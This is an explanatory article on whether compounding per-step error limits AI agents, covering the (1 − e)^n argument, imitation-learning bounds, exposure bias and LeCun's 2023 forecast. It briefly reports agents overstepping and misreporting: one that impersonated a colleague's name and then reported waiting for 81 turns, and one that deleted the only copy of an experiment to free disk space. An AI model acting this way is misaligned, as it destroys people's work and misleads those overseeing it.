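# Compounding per-step error as a limit on AI agents that act in a loop

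## The argument and its assumptions

A language model alone answers a prompt and stops. It becomes an agent, able to take a long series of actions towards a goal, when a short program calls it repeatedly, carries out the actions it chooses and feeds back the results. Each action is a chance to make a mistake, and later actions may build on that mistake. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and others have argued from this that the chance of staying on course shrinks exponentially with the length of the run. Whether accumulating error stops an agent before it gets far matters both to people who want to hand long jobs to agents and to people who worry about the harm an agent could do over a long plan.

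### From a language model to an agent

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Nearly all current models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own output. In ordinary generation the model cannot erase a token, so a bad one stays in the text and whatever follows has to continue from it.

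The program around the model is the scaffold, or "harness". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes how the model writes out an action, the scaffold parses that text and executes the action, and the scaffold then adds both the action and its outcome to the prompt for the next round. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition many engineers now accept.

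tidydesign's *What is an agent?* uses deleting files as an example. Suppose someone asks an agent to remove the duplicate photographs from a holiday folder. The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of available tools, such as tools for listing, comparing and deleting files. The model outputs a request to list the folder, and the scaffold runs the command and returns four hundred file names. The model picks two that look alike and requests a comparison. The scaffold reports that they match, and the model requests the deletion of one. This continues until the model writes a reply with no tool request, which ends the task under the convention that *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes for coding agents.

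Writing a scaffold for such an agent takes little engineering, so that difficulty does not explain any limit on agents' ability to complete long tasks. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, examined the code of a popular open-source coding agent and found that its core loop is 100 lines long. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of the tasks in a standard set of real software problems with that scaffold, according to the project's own page, mini-swe-agent's *The minimal AI software engineering agent*. The maintainers of SWE-bench, who publish that set, use the same program to compare models, and Epoch AI lists results from it on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer software tasks.

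### The formula

Take a task that needs n steps, and let e be the probability that any one step goes wrong. Each step then goes right with probability 1 − e. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so two steps both go right with probability (1 − e)², and all n go right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

At a per-step error rate of 1%, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time and 500 steps 0.7% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

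| Error rate per step (e) | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps | Length at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | about 0 | about 0 | 14 steps |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | about 0 | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 61% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from setting (1 − e)^n equal to one half and solving for n. For small e, the answer is about 0.69/e, which Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calls the half-life of a correct output. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can therefore take about ten times as many steps before its chance of still being correct falls to one half. The decay is still exponential at any fixed error rate above zero, but a reduction in e that looks modest can greatly increase the number of steps an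 agent can take before the decay becomes a problem.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has applied the same reasoning to agents that plan. Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors* quotes him as saying that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", until it is random whether the answer is correct. Taken literally, the formula gives much worse odds, with a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻²² that all 5,000 steps are right. To get all 5,000 steps right half the time, an agent would need an error rate of about 0.014%, or one mistake in about 7,200 steps.

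### Constant, independent, unrecoverable

Nobody disputes the algebra, but whether it describes a real agent depends on three assumptions that Miranda sets out: e is the same at every step, errors are independent, and errors are unrecoverable, meaning that after one occurs, no later steps can make the run succeed.

If the error rate were constant, listing a folder would be as risky for the agent with the photographs as deciding which of two nearly identical pictures to keep, and its four-hundredth action would be as safe as its first. Neither seems likely. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a more general formula that drops this assumption. The formula replaces e with a hazard rate, which is the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has not already failed, and multiplies (1 − hazard) over all the steps. When the hazard is constant, this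 reduces to (1 − e)^n. If the hazard is instead 1% at the first step, 0.5% at the second, a third of 1% at the third and so on, a run of 500 steps succeeds about 93% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a constant hazard of 1%.

The hazard could also rise. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier errors stay in the text and make later ones more likely, so the error rate grows by a fixed proportion at each step. If it started at 0.1% and grew by 1% a step, it would reach about 14% by step 500. The 0.1% and 1% are illustrative, and the paper does not fit its own parameters to data either. The exponential curve therefore depends on assuming a constant hazard, and only measurement can show how a real agent's hazard changes.

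The assumption that errors are independent holds up less well. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself has called it a strong assumption. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs using labels that mark individual steps as correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use (work in an interactive terminal). After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Errors plainly cluster, though part of the increase may come from hard tasks, which produce many errors whether or not the previous step was wrong. Wang and colleagues give this warning about observational data of this kind.

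Dependence between errors can make the success rate either higher or lower than (1 − e)^n, as Wang and colleagues hold. Suppose an agent makes no errors in 98 of every 100 runs and gets half its steps wrong in the other two. Its average error rate is 1% per step, yet about 98% of its 100-step runs are perfect, against the 37% expected if errors were independent. An agent that makes exactly one error in every 100-step run has the same average error rate, but none of its runs is perfect. The first agent is a counterexample to the claim in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) that if one error makes the next step harder, dependence can only lower the success rate, which would make (1 − e)^n an upper bound.

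In the case the puzzle paper describes, an error makes later errors more likely. This does not reduce the chance of a perfect run either, provided that e is the error rate when no error has yet occurred, because a perfect run contains no error that could raise the rate. It does reduce the chance of recovering after an error.

The argument depends most on its remaining assumption, that errors are unrecoverable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines a distance between the text a model generates and the correct text, and assumes that adding tokens never reduces that distance. For an agent, the assumption is sometimes true but often false. If the agent tries to delete a file that does not exist, the scaffold returns an error message and the agent can try again. If it deletes the only copy of a photograph, no later action can restore it. The e in the formula should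 count only unrecoverable errors. An agent that gets 1% of its actions wrong but can correct nine in ten of those mistakes has an unrecoverable error rate of 0.1%, which moves its half-way point on the simple formula from 69 actions to 693.

### What counts as a step

The formula works for any unit, as long as e and n refer to the same one. The units are easy to mix up because people state the argument about tokens and then apply it to agents, whose steps are usually actions.

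Suppose that an action takes 200 tokens to write and that any wrong token ruins it. A token error rate of 1% would then spoil 87% of actions. To get only 1% of its actions wrong, the agent would need a token error rate of about 0.005%. A job of 100 such actions is 20,000 tokens long, and the formula gives a 37% chance of success whether one counts actions or tokens. Either unit works, as long as the error rate and the number of steps are both measured in it.

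Many token errors do no harm, so a token error rate does not convert directly into a failure rate. Writing "remove" where "delete" would have been the better word in an agent's notes changes nothing, but writing a 7 for a 1 in a file name may delete the wrong photograph. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens are "key" tokens, which depend on distant context and determine whether the output is correct, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. They base this account on other researchers' studies and say that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark. Their account is therefore more a reason to doubt a uniform token error rate than a replacement for it.

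An action error rate also describes the model and its scaffold together. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) distinguishes the model, which chooses tokens, from the scaffold, which handles things like prompting, memory and tool-call routing, and treats the agent's action as the product of both. The same model can therefore have different action error rates in different scaffolds.

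The number of steps is also hard to define. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over a simulated company's chat, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run contains 98 actions and lasted 22 minutes, but it made only two changes outside the agent: the new account name and the misdirected message. It could therefore be counted as 98 steps or as two. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task. They also point out that failed attempts can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty, so a long log can be as much a result of errors as a cause of them. Some researchers instead measure a task by the time a skilled human would need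 for it, which makes e the chance of failure per minute of human work.

### Flawless runs and successful runs

The term "compounding error" is used for two claims, that a long run will probably contain a mistake and that it will probably fail to reach its goal. At an error rate of 1% per step, a run of a few hundred steps will nearly always contain a mistake, but people also seldom get through a day's work without one. Only the second claim would limit what an agent can do, and it follows from the first only if the agent cannot recover from its errors.

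The data that Rahman and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of how far the success rate can exceed the share of flawless runs, since a later step can make up for an error. The software-engineering runs averaged 28 steps. With an error rate of 3.0% after a correct step, about 43% of runs of that length would be flawless. But agents in that field solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they made a mistake, which would bring total success to about 84%. For computer use, with an average of 33 steps, an error rate of 5.3% and a recovery rate of only 19%, the same calculation gives about 17% flawless and 32% successful. These figures are illustrations, not measured success rates, because they use averages over easy and hard tasks and assume that every flawless run succeeds. Still, much of the difference between the two fields comes from recovery. Coding agents can learn from failing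 tests that something is wrong, while the computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but could not fix them.

The formula also underestimates success when a task doesn't require every nominal step. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks in simulated web services. If the subtasks had been independent and all necessary, the success rate on a chain would have equalled the product of the success rates on its parts. On 20-subtask chains, the observed rate was 33 percentage points higher. The grading explains some of this difference, because the benchmark checks only the final result and the earlier results it depends on, so a run could pass without completing all 20 subtasks. Successful runs on these chains made a median of 14 calls, so 20 is too large a value of n for such a chain.

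Finally, a successful run can contain an irreversible error. Rahman and colleagues report a case in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. This destroyed the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The benchmark still scored the run as solved because it checked only the project. Rahman and colleagues' audit found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. Whether an error counts as unrecoverable therefore depends on the criteria for judging the run, and the same agent can have a low rate of task failure and a higher rate of permanent damage.

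## 2010 to 2022: Compounding error in imitation learning and text generation

Robotics researchers encountered compounding error when teaching machines by example, long before anyone built an agent from a language model. They worked out how much an early mistake can degrade later performance and when correction keeps the damage small. Participants in the 2023 debate over LeCun's claim drew on this work.

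### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning means training a system to copy an expert's actions. An engineer records each situation the expert faces and the action the expert takes, then trains a model to predict the action from the situation. The trained model is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists autonomous driving among the method's classic applications, with an example from 1988.

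Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane, so every recorded image shows the road from there. The trained policy steers slightly too far left, and after a few seconds the car is half a metre off centre. The road looks different from this position, and no recording shows how to steer back. The policy is now more likely to make another mistake, which would take the car to a position even less like those in its training data.

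Standard supervised learning assumes that a model will face the same kind of examples it trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption because the policy's actions influence which situations come next. They also proved an upper bound on the resulting loss in performance, and this bound grows with the square of the length of the run.

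### How one mistake can spoil the rest

A run has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. For the car, a step could be one steering decision, with a cost of 1 whenever the car is outside its lane. The error rate ε is the chance that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. It resembles the e in the simple formula, but it measures the learner's errors only on the expert's path.

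The bound follows in four steps, here for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation:

1. Until its first deviation, the learner meets the same situations as the expert. The chance that the first deviation comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the learner's error rate on the expert's situations at that step.
2. After the deviation, ε gives no information about what the learner will do. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 in total.
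3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most the sum of ε_t × (T − t + 1) over all the steps.
4. No deviation can spoil more than T steps, and the ε_t add up to Tε, so the sum is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps it can spoil. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in the third step of the derivation is εT(T + 1)/2, or about half the final bound.

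Errors compound severely in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a learner predicts each symbol in a sequence from the one before. If the learner has a 1% error rate when it sees the correct previous symbol, it would make one mistake in 100 symbols on average. When it has to use its own previous output instead, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of about 29 mistakes in 100 symbols.

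### Corrections on the learner's own path

The car's recordings lack examples of recovery, so an obvious remedy is to collect some. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell did this with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The algorithm first trains a policy on the expert's own runs, as behaviour cloning does. It then lets that policy act and records the situations it gets into, and the expert supplies the right action for each. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. After several rounds, it keeps the policy that does best on held-out data.

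The analysis uses one more quantity, u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner drives for the first t steps and the expert drives the rest, moving the handover one step later changes only who chooses one action. The learner and the expert disagree on that action with some probability, and a disagreement adds at most u to the total cost. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end therefore adds at most uTε, where ε is now the learner's average error rate in the situations it gets into itself.

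Ross and colleagues prove that one of the policies DAgger produces has a cost at most uTε plus a constant above the expert's. The proof assumes enough data, a strongly convex training loss and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations collected over the rounds. It can be higher than the error rate on the expert's path alone, because the policy must learn both normal driving and recovery.

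How much DAgger helps depends on u. If the expert can steer a drifting car back into its lane within two seconds, u is small and stays small however long the drive is. If the agent makes an error that even the expert can't recover from, such as driving off a cliff, u can be close to T, and uTε is then no better than T²ε.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A human demonstrated the steering. Behaviour cloning did not improve as they added more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and contained little about recovering from errors. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds of training, whereas with DAgger it never fell after 15 rounds.

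They saw a similar failure in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from an obstacle at close range. These were simple video game controllers, but the results isolate the cause well, since the controllers learned to recover only when their training data included corrections and not just more flawless demonstrations.

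### A numerical example

Suppose the car makes ten steering decisions a second, with an error rate of 0.01% per decision, and that a mistake adds at most 20 steps outside the lane if the expert takes over. The table uses the same error rate on the expert's path and the learner's own, and leaves out DAgger's added constant. The last column is calculated as if errors were independent.

| Steps (T) | Driving time | Most steps outside the lane, behaviour cloning (T²ε) | Most steps outside the lane, DAgger (uTε) | Chance of no mistake |
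|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 100 | 2 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 200 seconds | 400 | 4 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 10,000 | 20 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 100,000 (every step) | 200 | 0.005% |

The two middle columns give upper limits on the expected cost. Both limits grow polynomially, so doubling the length of the drive multiplies the first by four and the second by two. The last column gives the probability of a flawless run, which falls exponentially as the drive gets longer. On a drive of 100,000 steps the car will almost certainly make a mistake, but with DAgger it spends on average at most 0.2% of the drive outside its lane.

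The quadratic bound and the exponential formula can describe the same situation. If each mistake spoils the rest of the run and errors occur independently at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 48 in a run of 1,000 and about 3,700 in a run of 10,000. The growth is close to quadratic at first, then slows because the number of spoiled steps cannot exceed the length of the run. As in the original argument, the choice between T²ε and uTε therefore depends on whether the system can recover.

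### Exposure bias in generated text

Language models learn to write much as the car learns to drive. During training, the model predicts each token of a human-written text from the true preceding text, a method called teacher forcing. When it generates text, the context includes its own earlier output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) showed that teacher forcing is equivalent to behaviour cloning under a suitable choice of loss, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

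Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015, in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their method randomly replaces some of the true previous tokens with the model's own predictions, and does so more often as training goes on. The model thus practices on its own output, as in DAgger, but without an expert to say what should come next. If the original text reads "They drove home on Friday" and the model puts "on" in place of "home", the target for the next word is still "on", so training rewards "They drove on on Friday". A DAgger expert would have supplied a new continuation for the changed sentence.

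Researchers disagreed about how much harm exposure bias did. Arora and colleagues cite two studies from 2019 that confirmed an effect and a third, by He and colleagues, which found that language models can recover from their errors by themselves. To settle the question, Arora and colleagues directly measured how error accumulated in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters.

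They used a copy of GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia articles, as the standard for what the next token should have been. The error at each token was the logarithm of the ratio of this reference model's probability for that token to the tested model's. They first averaged the error over real Wikipedia text, which gave the per-token error without exposure bias. Then they gave the tested model the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages, let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens, and measured the error on the text it generated. Without compounding, the total error over T tokens would be T times the per-token average from real text.

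The total grew faster than that, on a curve that Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic. The excess depended on how the program chose tokens from the model's probabilities. It was 61% when the program always took the most probable token (over 70% according to a figure caption in the same paper), 39% when it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, and 25% when it drew them with extra randomness.

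These numbers are far below the worst case. For a text of 500 tokens, an excess of 61% makes the total error about 800 times the per-token error, compared with 500 times if errors don't compound and 250,000 times at the T²ε limit. The curve may be quadratic, but the quadratic part was small over this range.

The benefit of randomness is also odd under the simple argument, because drawing less probable tokens should produce more deviations. GPT-2 tended to get stuck in a loop when it always took the most probable token. In one example, it repeatedly wrote the same sentence about a broken naval blockade. About 90% of the four-token sequences in such output were repeats, compared with 16% with extra randomness and 3% in human text. Arora and colleagues suggest that an occasional random choice keeps the text from drifting too far from the model's training data.

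The study also found that perplexity, the standard test score for language models, barely reflects this problem. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of human-written text. Its logarithm correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the per-token error when the preceding text was human-written, but the correlation was only 0.40 when the model had generated the preceding text itself.

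The experiment provides limited evidence about agents. It measures error as disagreement with a related model about probabilities, so it counts harmless changes of wording as errors and does not measure whether a task failed. GPT-2 also had no tools and received no feedback. Researchers have since tested much stronger models for a related effect, self-conditioning.

### When a longer run carries no penalty

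Fourteen years after the quadratic bound, Foster, Block and Misra showed that behaviour cloning can avoid it. Their result for a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same situation, has these conditions:

- Training minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models normally train on this loss.
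- The set of policies available to the training process contains the expert's own policy.
- The total reward for a run lies between 0 and a fixed number R, however long the run is.
- The complexity of the set of policies, measured by the logarithm of their number N, does not grow with the length of the run. This is usually the case when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does.
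- The demonstrations are complete runs of the same length as those the learner will have to perform.

With m demonstrations, the learner's expected total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most 8R × ln(2N/δ)/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. The run length T does not appear in this bound. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4%, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

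This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who started from a given per-step error rate and assumed the worst about how errors are spread. They multiplied that rate by T to bound the chance of any deviation during a run. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly by treating the whole run as one object. The two bounds can differ widely when errors cluster in a few runs.

How many demonstrations the learner needs for a given accuracy depends on the conditions. The table follows from their bounds.

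| Expert and policies | Total reward stays within a fixed limit | Total reward can grow with T |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | does not grow with T | grows as T |
| Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step | grows as T | grows as T² |
| Expert with random choices, shared parameters | does not grow with T | grows as T² in general |

The last row matters most for text, because human writers do not always continue the same passage the same way. Length still does not increase the error if the total reward has a fixed limit, but accuracy improves more slowly, with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Where the reward can grow with T, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T instead of T² if no single action changes the expected total by more than a fixed amount, which is again a condition on recovery.

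Foster and colleagues also prove that DAgger and similar methods cannot improve on these rates for every set of policies with shared parameters. Corrections can still help in particular problems, such as one they construct in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but the right response to a mistake is easy to learn. Behaviour cloning has to learn the hard action, while DAgger can get it wrong and correct the mistake at the next step.

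In their experiments with a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not rise significantly with the length of the run. It did rise in a text task where a small model had to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order. Longer sequences required a more complex network, which breaks the condition on complexity. Long jobs for agents may well resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, since a plan of 1,000 actions can involve dependencies that a plan of ten does not.

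The theorem also compares only learners that were each trained on full-length demonstrations, so it gives no guarantee for a system trained on runs of 100 steps and then allowed to act for 10,000.

### When the model cannot match its source

The assumption that the expert's policy is among those available is hard to accept for language, because no one expects a model to contain an exact copy of the process that produced human writing. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this assumption, the quality of text generated after ordinary next-token training is no longer independent of length and can get worse as the sequence grows.

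In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) reached a more favourable result with a different measure of error. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over texts from the true source, of the logarithm of the ratio between a text's true probability and the probability the model gives it. Joint KL is this divergence for the whole sequence, and it equals the sum of the divergences at each token, with the true preceding text as context. Minimising it is therefore the same as ordinary next-token training on unlimited data.

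Their main bound assumes m independent training sequences of length T, a finite set of N possible next-token rules, and a fixed limit G on the logarithm of the ratio between true and model probabilities at any token. The true source need not be in the set. If the model uses the same rule at every position, then for any η above 0, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

joint KL of the trained model ≤ (1 + η) × (joint KL of the best available model) + ((1 + η)²/η) × (GT + 1) × ln(N/δ)/m

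The first term is the approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data. Its multiplier, 1 + η, does not depend on T, whereas under the squared Hellinger distance, which Rohatgi and colleagues used, the multiplier can grow in proportion to T for computationally practical methods. The second term is the estimation error, which comes from limited data. It grows linearly with T but shrinks with more training sequences. Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order TG² × ln(N)/m for models with a separate rule at each position, and argue that the linear growth carries over to shared rules when the true source lies outside the set.

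They call the growing multiplier an artefact of the Hellinger measure. That is a fair point about the multiplier, but changing the measure does not change the text a model produces. The joint KL of the best available model is a sum over tokens, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of mismatch typically grows with length. Suppose that even the best model has a divergence of 0.001 at each token. For a task scored between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the loss in expected score to the square root of half the joint KL. The loss is then at most 0.1 for 20 tokens and 0.32 for 200. At 2,000 tokens the limit reaches 1, the whole range of the score, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual loss could still be small, because the inequality allows for a task in which every difference from the source lowers the score.

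## 2023: LeCun's claim that autoregressive models are doomed

On 24 March 2023, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a public debate titled *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued yes, together with Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning. David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan argued no. In an argument that had little to do with the senses, LeCun called autoregressive language models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes" because every token they produce is another chance to go wrong. He predicted that nobody in their right mind would be using them in five years.

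### Two trees

LeCun pictures all possible sequences of tokens as a tree that starts at the prompt and splits at each step into one branch for every possible next token. A much smaller tree inside it contains only the correct answers. A model that writes an answer follows a single path through the full tree, and e is the probability that any given token takes that path out of the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)^n.

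In a written version from 2023, LeCun added that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that are fluent without being autoregressive. LeCun (2024) drew both trees in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, and wrote, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

LeCun has not always stated that his argument assumes errors are independent. The Harvard slides give the formula without mentioning independence. Sawtell-Rickson reports that LeCun did mention it in an interview the same year with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model's training might instead pull its text back towards the truth. LeCun also included the words "assuming independence of errors" in a 2025 keynote at the AI Action Summit, according to MCnad's *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, and in a seminar at NYU that September, according to the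 marketing news site PPC Land. MCnad thinks the argument goes wrong at this assumption.

The independence clause matters less than the dispute suggests, because the formula holds even without independence if e is a constant hazard rate. The formula also assumes that errors are unrecoverable. That assumption is built into the tree drawing, where a path that leaves a branch can never rejoin it.

The argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and its first word is "Sydney". If the smaller tree contains only answers that go straight to the right city, the model has already left it. But the answer could continue "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra", which is true. If that answer counts, the word "Sydney" was still inside the tree, and so is nearly any mistake the model could later retract.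 By that standard, very few single tokens make a correct answer impossible. Whether the model ends up with a correct answer then depends on how often it actually retracts its mistakes, which the formula doesn't include.

### The redesign and the forecast

LeCun instead proposes a system that plans before it acts. Its world model predicts the state that would result from taking an imagined series of actions in the present situation. The system scores this state by its distance from the goal, adds fixed safety conditions to the score, and searches for the actions that score best. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at NYU to Paris. The top level of the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane, and lower levels cover how to reach the street and find a taxi.

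This design is still subject to compounding error on its own. It applies the same world model repeatedly to its own predictions, so a small error in the first predicted state can grow in later ones. LeCun equates the procedure with model predictive control, an engineering method in which the controller normally replans after each real observation. The new observation keeps the error from building up. An agent built on a language model also gets a new observation after every action, through its scaffold.

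Miranda makes a related point about LeCun's preferred alternative, energy-based models, which score how well an answer fits a question. If autoregressive models can recover from errors with the help of a verifier (anything that tests whether a step or result is right), Miranda thinks the important comparison is between autoregressive models with and without one. Adding a compiler or a test suite to a scaffold would hardly be a major redesign of the model.

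LeCun repeated his forecast in a talk at Northeastern University in May 2023. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he expected ChatGPT to fade into obscurity within five years as other architectures replaced autoregressive models. The notes also include the remark that a planner on top of the model can solve the problem, as can a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

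Both forecasts expire in the spring of 2028. In October 2026 nearly all leading language models are still autoregressive, so the forecast, taken literally, looks likely to fail. LeCun could claim some credit for the planning and feedback that developers have since added, but they added these to autoregressive models rather than replacing the models.

### Multiplication as evidence

Next to the formula, LeCun's Harvard slide cites one study, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested language models on three kinds of problem that need many exact steps: multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two that are next to each other. The tests ran between January and May 2023, so the results were not yet out when LeCun spoke at NYU in March.

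GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%, but accuracy fell to near zero on larger problems. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) re-examined this result in *The Architecture of Errors*. They give GPT-4's accuracy on four-digit numbers as 4%, and argue that no constant error rate can produce both 59% and 4%.

The drop in accuracy from 59% on three-digit multiplication to 4% on four-digit multiplication is larger than a constant error rate per step would produce. Long multiplication takes 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 16 for two four-digit numbers. If every product carries the same risk of error, 59% accuracy on the smaller problem implies an error rate of 5.7% per product, which would give 39% accuracy on the larger one. An accuracy of 4% would require an error rate of 18% per product or, at the constant rate, about 6.1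 times as many steps as the smaller problem. The additions and carries grow roughly in line with the products, so including them does not explain the difference.

The formula fits less well if the steps are tokens, as in LeCun's version. When a model writes only the answer, the answer's length grows from at most six digits to at most eight, and the formula would predict an accuracy of about 50%.

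Mikhail Arbuzov also led the work on *Beyond Exponential Decay*, so this is not an independent check of a rival theory, but anyone can check the calculation. A fall steeper than the formula predicts won't reassure people who rely on these models, but it suggests that the models failed for some reason other than an equal risk of error adding up at each step.

Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they match patterns from their training data instead of learning the procedure. They trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on problems of the same sizes as those in its training data but dropped sharply on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples spelled out every intermediate step. If GPT-4 worked in a similar way, its error rate would jump where problems stop resembling its training data, which would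 explain why four-digit problems were so much harder than three-digit ones.

Dziri and colleagues also sorted the errors in the models' written working. In a local error, the model gets a calculation wrong although its inputs are right. In a propagation error, it calculates correctly from a number that was already wrong. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, which is the compounding LeCun has in mind. But a model could still reach the right answer despite errors in its working. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one such error. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised some answers.

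The paper also contains two proofs that errors accumulate exponentially. One covers tasks in which a final step combines separate calculations, like the rows of a long multiplication. For this proof, Dziri and colleagues assume that errors are independent and that wrong parts seldom combine into the right total.

The other proof covers a model that repeats a calculation on its own output. Each step has an error rate ε, and after an error the probability of returning to the right value is at most c. As the number of steps grows, their upper bound on success falls towards c/(c + ε), which is above zero. They expect c to be far smaller than ε because they count only lucky returns, where a calculation on a wrong number happens to give the right one. A model that detects an error and redoes the step could have a much larger c.

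Dziri and colleagues limit their conclusions to models used "out-of-the-box" and recommend combining them with planning modules or methods that refine a first attempt. An agent can also use a calculator for multiplication. LeCun's 2024 slides listed calculators, search engines and database queries among the tools that autoregressive models were not good at using. That criticism holds up poorly now, since the agents of 2026 do most of their work through tools.

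### The exchange on LessWrong

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, developed a more careful version of LeCun's argument in 2023. The post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes the user Razied, who agreed with LeCun and restated the problem as one of behaviour cloning. Like the car that drifts off the centre of its lane, a model that continues from its own output has few training examples of how to recover from an error.

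In Razied's example, ChatGPT plays a game of chess with a written commentary and at some point writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books do not contain that kind of mistake, so the model has little to guide it. It continues as if the statement were true, and its moves eventually become nonsense.

Razied later repeated the test with GPT-4 playing Black against Stockfish, a strong chess program. GPT-4 played legal and decent moves for much longer than its predecessor, until White captured Black's last rook on move 25. GPT-4 then proposed three illegal recaptures and chose to recapture with a rook that Black no longer had. As the prompt required for every move, GPT-4 then wrote out a legality check, in which it wrongly concluded that the capture was legal.

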